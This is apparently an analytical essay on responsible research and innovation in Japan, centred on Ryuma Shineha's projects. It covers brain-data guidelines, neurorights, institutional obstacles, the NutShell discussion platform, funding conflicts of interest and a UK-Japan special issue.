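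NICT says it may revise the guidelines again and names the combination of brain data and generative AI as a subject to watch. In July 2024 a separate Moonshot project published a guidebook for companies that sell brain technology to consumers, a use that NICT had treated mainly as a future possibility. The project's leader, Ryota Kanai, had been an outside reviewer of NICT's guidelines. In Keio University's announcement, *ブレイン・テック ガイドブック vol.2* (2024), he says the guidebook is not meant to set rules or standards either.

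Some scholars and campaigners want stronger protection through "neurorights", such as a right to mental privacy. One objection is that a single list of rights would ignore differences between cultures. Ishida and Shineha answered it in a 2023 commentary whose title defends "the cultural insensitivity of neurorights". In a 2024 Japanese article, they reconsidered neurorights and asked how people should discuss the ELSI of advanced neuroscience. The committee's recommendations cover some of the same interests, but the committee asks companies to behave well and gives individuals no new right to enforce.

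### Does responsibility serve promotion?

Shineha argues for rule-making on grounds of competition as well as protection. In *Dr. Ryuma Shineha, Associate Professor*, an Osaka University profile from December 2024, he describes three pillars of innovation: making breakthroughs, articulating and advocating the new values that come out of them, and making rules for using them. He says a country competing internationally in research needs all three. This is plausible, because people still have to decide what a breakthrough is for, and companies may hesitate to use it if they do not know what society will accept. Shineha has also written a commentary on international competition over "soft law", meaning guidelines and standards that influence behaviour without legal force. Both sets of guidelines in this section are soft law.

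He has taken the same approach to business. Osaka University's ELSI centre has worked since 2020 with the research arm of Mercari, an online marketplace for second-hand goods. *The Role of Humanities and Social Sciences Researchers in Industry-Academia Joint Research* (Shikano, Higo and colleagues, 2024) describes the collaboration and what humanities and social science scholars contributed. Shineha and a Mercari researcher are among the co-authors, so this is the partners' own assessment. Shineha says the joint research uses methods from his RRI assessment. He and the same Mercari researcher also took part in a RInCA discussion on how being ethical can make a data business more competitive.

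There may be other reasons to be responsible, even if competitiveness requires it. In the same profile, Shineha values public communication for making rule-making more transparent and improving its quality. The competitiveness argument may simply be the one most likely to persuade a ministry or a company. But it gives a company no reason to be responsible when responsibility and competitiveness conflict, for example when the company could make more money by exploiting people's cravings.

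NICT states that the main purpose of the brain-data guidelines is to promote the use of the technology, and the committee believed that the lack of such guidance was holding it back. The project that produced the guidelines belonged to a programme with openly commercial aims. According to the Cabinet Office's summary for fiscal 2022, *脳情報から知覚情報を推定するAI技術*, the government allotted the programme an extra 180 million yen, planned guidelines for companies, and estimated a market of 1.1 trillion yen by 2030. CiNet (2022) reports that a parallel study group examined uses such as neuromarketing, which applies brain research to selling, and ways to make Japan more competitive in the field.

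The choice of participants suggests the same conclusion. NTT Data had a seat on the committee after it had already announced commercial uses of the technology, and staff from its consulting arm served as the secretariat. Four of the five outside reviewers in 2023 worked for companies. The published list of participants includes academics in law and psychology but no consumer or patient organisation, although several provisions concern people with addictions or mental illness.

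Even so, the committee did more than approve the technology, since a company that followed its advice on addiction and eating disorders would have to give up some profitable advertising. But the committee's task was to work out how companies could use brain data acceptably, so it had little scope to ask whether they should use it to sell things at all. Yoshizawa and his co-authors had left that kind of question open for molecular robotics, suggesting that scenarios of good and bad futures could help set the research agenda, including by "deliberately not supporting" some lines of development.

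## Reflexivity and the institutional obstacles Shineha identifies

Reflexivity is the hardest of the four dimensions to document. When a committee rewrites a guideline, anyone can compare the two versions, but researchers can question their own assumptions without leaving a record, or claim to have done so when they have not. In Shineha's case, the best evidence is the problems he reports in his own projects and a younger colleague's study of the team at work.

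Many of these problems are institutional. A scientist may be willing to discuss the purpose of her research but have no time, nobody trained to discuss it with, and no reward for trying. Shineha studied such conditions in a project on education, evaluation and politics that ran from fiscal 2017 to 2020. The project cost about 13 million yen in total, roughly what RInCA can give one project in a year.

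### Learned societies, indicators and politics

The project treated learned societies as places where scientists might learn about RRI. Shineha's survey of 133 biological societies, conducted as part of the project, suggested that many were unprepared for that role. The Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine was more promising. Yoshimi Yashiro, a team member with close ties to the society, led work on conference sessions about ELSI and on the discussion tool for the citizen workshop that revealed the worry about longer working lives.

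The team also meant to draft RRI guidelines for regenerative medicine. Shineha lists this as unfinished in the project's Japanese final report, and his later report on the RInCA project claims progress on guidelines only for molecular robotics and neuroscience. He doesn't explain why, but the size of the field may be one reason. Molecular roboticists could present their guidelines at a single meeting, whereas the regenerative medicine society has well over a thousand members.

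Asako Okamura, of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, led the work on evaluation. A funder that wants to reward RRI needs a way to recognise it. Although European bodies had already proposed indicators, Okamura's group held repeated workshops to build its own, starting from participants' ideas of a desirable relationship between science and society. Shineha counts the resulting paper among the project's main achievements, but he does not report that any funder or university adopted the indicators.

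Evaluation matters because public communication competes with the work that advances a scientist's career. In a 2017 article in the journal *Regenerative Therapy*, Shineha and his colleagues reported that stem cell and regenerative medicine researchers lacked the time, funding and opportunities to communicate with the public, and lacked an evaluation system that recognised such communication. Training alone would not remove those barriers. An indicator might help with evaluation, but scientists could learn to satisfy it without changing much else.

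The work on politics concerned dual use. Shishin Kawamoto and Mikihito Tanaka used text mining to analyse debates on the subject in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and the political theorist Wataru Sano considered what the results meant. Shineha says the data point to a problem of "political bleaching". He does not define the phrase, but it seems to mean that people discuss dual use as if it had little to do with power. He concedes that the team made little progress in working out the political effects of this bleaching. In a 2020 book chapter, Ken Kawamura, Shineha and three colleagues treated dual use, regenerative medicine and nanotechnology as case studies of the contexts for ELSI and RRI in Japan.

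Shineha's broader criticism is that RRI scholars have written a lot about listening to citizens and little about how this relates to "raw" politics. In Japan, he argues, national security and American pressure have repeatedly swayed science policy. He also calls for more work, preferably with political scientists, on the political misuse of public participation and the power of markets. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Building alternative practices for RRI in Japan and the UK*, participants in a 2019 workshop in Edinburgh similarly thought RRI tended to overemphasise what scientists do and underemphasise the economic forces that drive research. The neglect of politics is a serious gap now that the seventh Basic Plan promotes dual-use research, because a well-run dialogue with biologists will not settle what the defence ministry may do with their results.

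### Getting experts to discuss controversial subjects

Shineha expected experts to avoid discussing controversial subjects, especially while a controversy was still going on, but he could rely on existing trust to bring them into these discussions. That trust took years to build in molecular robotics and does not help a newcomer in another field. The team therefore also tried NutShell, an online platform where scientists and others could decide together what needed discussing.

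By fiscal 2021 a few volunteers had tried a prototype of NutShell, using COVID-19 as an example. The team learned from follow-up interviews that people had hardly used some functions and needed others to make the discussion livelier. The team concluded that NutShell could not support proper deliberation by itself.

The team then held a focus group with three young molecular roboticists to find out what they would want to discuss. Scientists needed questions they found easy to talk about, perhaps drawn from science fiction, and not just science news. The interviews also produced requirements for the platform. The organisers should know who every member is, but members should be able to comment anonymously, start their own discussions, and reveal their names to each other by agreement. Anonymity is a sensible response to experts' reluctance, since a junior researcher could question her own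 field without her professor finding out.

NutShell never reached that stage. It ran too slowly for frequent use, and other developers released similar services during the pandemic. In 2023 the team compared four existing platforms, including Reddit and Slack, and chose Discord, a chat service, for a trial with seven of its own members. The trial suggested that people need a format that invites frank, personal comments rather than detached remarks on a linked article, and that they need to feel safe making them. But a trial with seven colleagues is a poor test of whether wary strangers will speak. Shineha decided to combine existing online tools with online workshops, and began writing up the failed attempt so that others could learn from it.

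### Know-how, training and jobs

Another obstacle was that the skills needed for this work tended to stay with the people who had them. For example, someone planning a discussion has to judge how closely a past controversy should resemble the new technology, and whether to treat a problem as something to foresee or something that has already happened. Shineha says that in his earlier projects, this kind of knowledge was not refined and too little of it was written down.

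The RInCA team responded by publishing discussion tools and working papers, and Shineha edited an introductory textbook with Koichi Mikami of Keio University. The team's methods were harder to pass on. In his English summary, Shineha says the team "manualized" its know-how, but in the Japanese text he lists publishing it as a future task and says demand for manuals is high. People at newly founded ELSI centres around Japan were also contacting his team for advice. The advice helped the centres, but their requests show how much they still depended on a few experienced people.

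Training more people is difficult because of how universities divide subjects. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences usually learn little about daily laboratory work, and they may not know the range of methods in their own disciplines. Shineha hired people with doctorates in science or engineering alongside philosophers and social scientists, and arranged frequent contact with working scientists. NutShell gave ethicists and historians who had never run a dialogue their first experience of designing one, which he counts as a benefit of the failure.

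He found that young researchers had more trouble entering an unfamiliar field than he had expected. They needed time to work out how a subject such as molecular robotics connected with their own discipline. They also had to learn, largely through misunderstandings, to use words that made sense to their scientific partners. Shineha concludes that they need more opportunities, ideally ones where they can "fail safely", and that universities offer few of these between undergraduate teaching and a funded project.

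Failure is especially risky in a funded project, because its staff need results before the money runs out. Shineha presents his younger colleagues' careers as a success and does not complain about short-term posts. Of the six he lists, by 2024 one had obtained a tenured lectureship, two were on the tenure track and one had become a professor. The other two had moved to assistant posts at different centres within their universities. These outcomes are good for the individuals and may spread RRI to more universities, but they also mean that the team largely dispersed as the project ended, before it had published its methods. A new team would have to rebuild the relationships with scientists that Shineha considers one of the project's main assets.

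### ELSIfication and the ethnography of RRI

Shineha also warns that scholars who make a career of ELSI and RRI can lose their critical attitude to science if they do this work unreflectively, and so end up doing what critics call ELSIfication. Even an honest philosopher who spends three years helping roboticists run public events may come to see the field's problems much as the roboticists do.

The team responded by studying itself. Sho Morishita, one of its younger members, began an "RRI ethnography", in which he took part in the work on molecular robotics while observing and describing it. He studies how scholars in the humanities and social sciences turn themselves into "ELSI/RRI researchers", and how they may become alienated from their own expertise and internalise the norms of RRI in the process. By describing these changes, he hopes to show the gap between RRI's ideals and what people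 do.

According to the early results, scholars need to feel that they can make full use of their expertise for participation to be worthwhile. In some cases, though, it may be important to include someone with a humanities or social science perspective even if that person finds participating unsatisfying. Project leaders should be careful with this second finding, because it could become an excuse for giving people dull work.

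Morishita published a preliminary essay in the Japanese philosophy magazine *Philcul* in 2023, and the team was still preparing a fuller account when Shineha wrote his final report. An insider can notice things that an outside evaluator would miss, such as boredom or a criticism that nobody voices in a meeting. But Morishita held a research post at Shineha's centre, so he was studying a project whose leader could affect his career. The ethnography is therefore better suited to finding problems than to reassuring outsiders that there are none.

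### Can researchers stay critical of programmes that fund them?

The same conflict of interest exists at the level of the whole field. JST, which funded Shineha's RInCA project through RISTEX, also funds scientific research. Shineha has advised the part of the Moonshot programme on controlling extreme weather. He also agreed to chair the 2024 annual meeting of a Japanese research society on building cells, which many synthetic biologists and molecular roboticists attend. As chair, he could put ELSI and RRI on the programme, which few social scientists can do at a scientific conference, but he also became responsible for making the field's main event a success.

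The growth of science communication in Japan is a discouraging precedent. In 2005 the government funded three university programmes in the subject, and scholars of science and society grew in number and gained jobs and influence as a result. They wanted two-way discussion, but they did not change the terms on which the government employed them. Policymakers largely went on assuming that if scientists explained their work better, the public would accept it, and this changed little even after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

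Still, keeping away from scientists would have drawbacks too. The molecular roboticists learned about traceability from farmers because people they trusted arranged the conversation. Shineha has also been fairly candid with his funders about what failed, and he used a report to JST to explain why critics distrust ELSI.

His record suggests that funded researchers can criticise how scientists conduct and discuss their work, but it provides less evidence that they can say a line of research should stop. Shineha lists guidelines, tools, publications and trained people as outcomes of the RInCA project, but no advice to abandon anything. Perhaps none of the five fields deserved such advice. But a scholar who gave it would risk losing access to the laboratories she studies, and probably her next grant. Funding some ELSI research separately from the programmes it examines would be a partial remedy,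 because a negative conclusion would then not threaten the researcher's job.

### Alternative practices in Britain and Japan

Scholars in Britain have similar worries. In 2019 British and Japanese researchers, including Shineha, began working together with a British grant. UKRI's *Developing 'Alternative Practices' for Responsible Research and Innovation*, the public record of the grant, describes two dangers. RRI could shrink into "a set of boxes to be ticked", and Western countries could export their "best practices" to places where they do not fit. Japanese researchers looking for an established model might then copy a version of RRI that was already too narrow.

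Seven researchers from Japan attended the first workshop, in Edinburgh in March 2019. The second was planned for Tokyo a year later but moved online because of the pandemic. The journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society* published the resulting special issue in 2026 as Volume 20, Issue 2.

Erika Szymanski, Koichi Mikami and Jane Calvert wrote the introduction, *Welcome toトピアTopia!*, as a visitor's guide to an imaginary island holiday park. They argue that nobody can discuss RRI properly without saying where it takes place. They recommend "alternative practices", meaning "heuristics that inspire adaptation in context", over best practices from countries that have invested heavily in RRI. They also complain of pressure on scholars of science and technology to do "rote service work" under RRI mandates, and turn to experiment and play partly to make the work more interesting and enjoyable.

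This is in tension with Shineha's effort to turn RRI assessment into a general model with manuals. A manual that only explained how to find the issues would still leave room for adaptation, but using it would take judgement, which Shineha found young researchers have few chances to develop. A beginner in a new ELSI centre may therefore need a fairly detailed manual before she can adapt anything.

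Shineha is a co-author of two of the articles. In *The Soba Restaurant and the Oyster Bar*, he and four colleagues look back on events they took part in through their work on British synthetic biology and Japanese molecular robotics. These included a multidisciplinary workshop, a public event, an art performance and panels at scientific conferences. Scientists and engineers controlled many of the events and had already decided what the social scientists were there to do. Even when the social scientists organised their own events, they found it hard to challenge established habits and the usual view of how the natural and social sciences relate. The most provocative and productive conversations often took place at the edges of formal events, over meals in the two restaurants of the title.

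This is plausible, since people are more willing to admit doubts over dinner than on a panel. It also fits what the team learned from NutShell about frankness and safety. But the evidence is the participants' own experience, and a good conversation does not necessarily change anyone's research. Dinners also exclude people. The farmers and museum visitors who contributed to the work on molecular robots would not normally be there, and neither would a scientist who had to go home to look after children. The public also cannot find out what the diners discussed. Informal meetings are probably best used to build the trust that experts need before they will speak openly elsewhere.

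Funders can make room for spontaneous conversation by paying for longer visits and leaving gaps in the programme. The title of Raman and Santos's commentary in the special issue, *Informal, Institutional and Interdependent Openings for Responsible Research and Innovation*, refers to both informal and institutional openings.

The other article is Fujigaki, Shineha and colleagues' *Histories of Scientific Responsibility in Japan and the United Kingdom*. The same four scholars set out its argument in an earlier project summary, *Histories of "responsibility" in Japan and the UK*: scientists have used the word "responsibility" strategically to promote their preferred view of how science should relate to society. Their examples include the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and the new left of the 1970s. Japanese physicists helped define scientific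 responsibility internationally after the war because they represented the only country to have suffered nuclear attack.

The most useful point for RRI is that scientists who accept one kind of responsibility may protect themselves from another. Molecular roboticists, for instance, could conscientiously write guidelines on basic research and still treat the resulting products as somebody else's concern, a gap that Komiya and his colleagues acknowledge. A reflexive researcher would ask which responsibilities a commitment leaves out and who benefits from the omission.

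Arisa Ema and Jane Calvert, who also contributed to the special issue, compare their long experience working with AI researchers in Japan and synthetic biologists in Britain. In *responsible research and innovation as long term collaboration*, a summary of an earlier presentation, they report that the ELSI label had been productive for research on AI in Japan but could be a constraint in British synthetic biology. A funder that dropped the term in Japan because European scholars consider it outdated might therefore prevent useful work. Ema and Calvert favour collaborations that grow informally over many years, so that the disciplines share responsibility instead of leaving it to the social scientist.

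Japanese institutions do not always plan on that timescale. Keio University, where Shineha now works, has a centre for RRI with a stated operating period of one year. The university may extend that period, but Komiya's team needed more than a year to write its guidelines for basic research.
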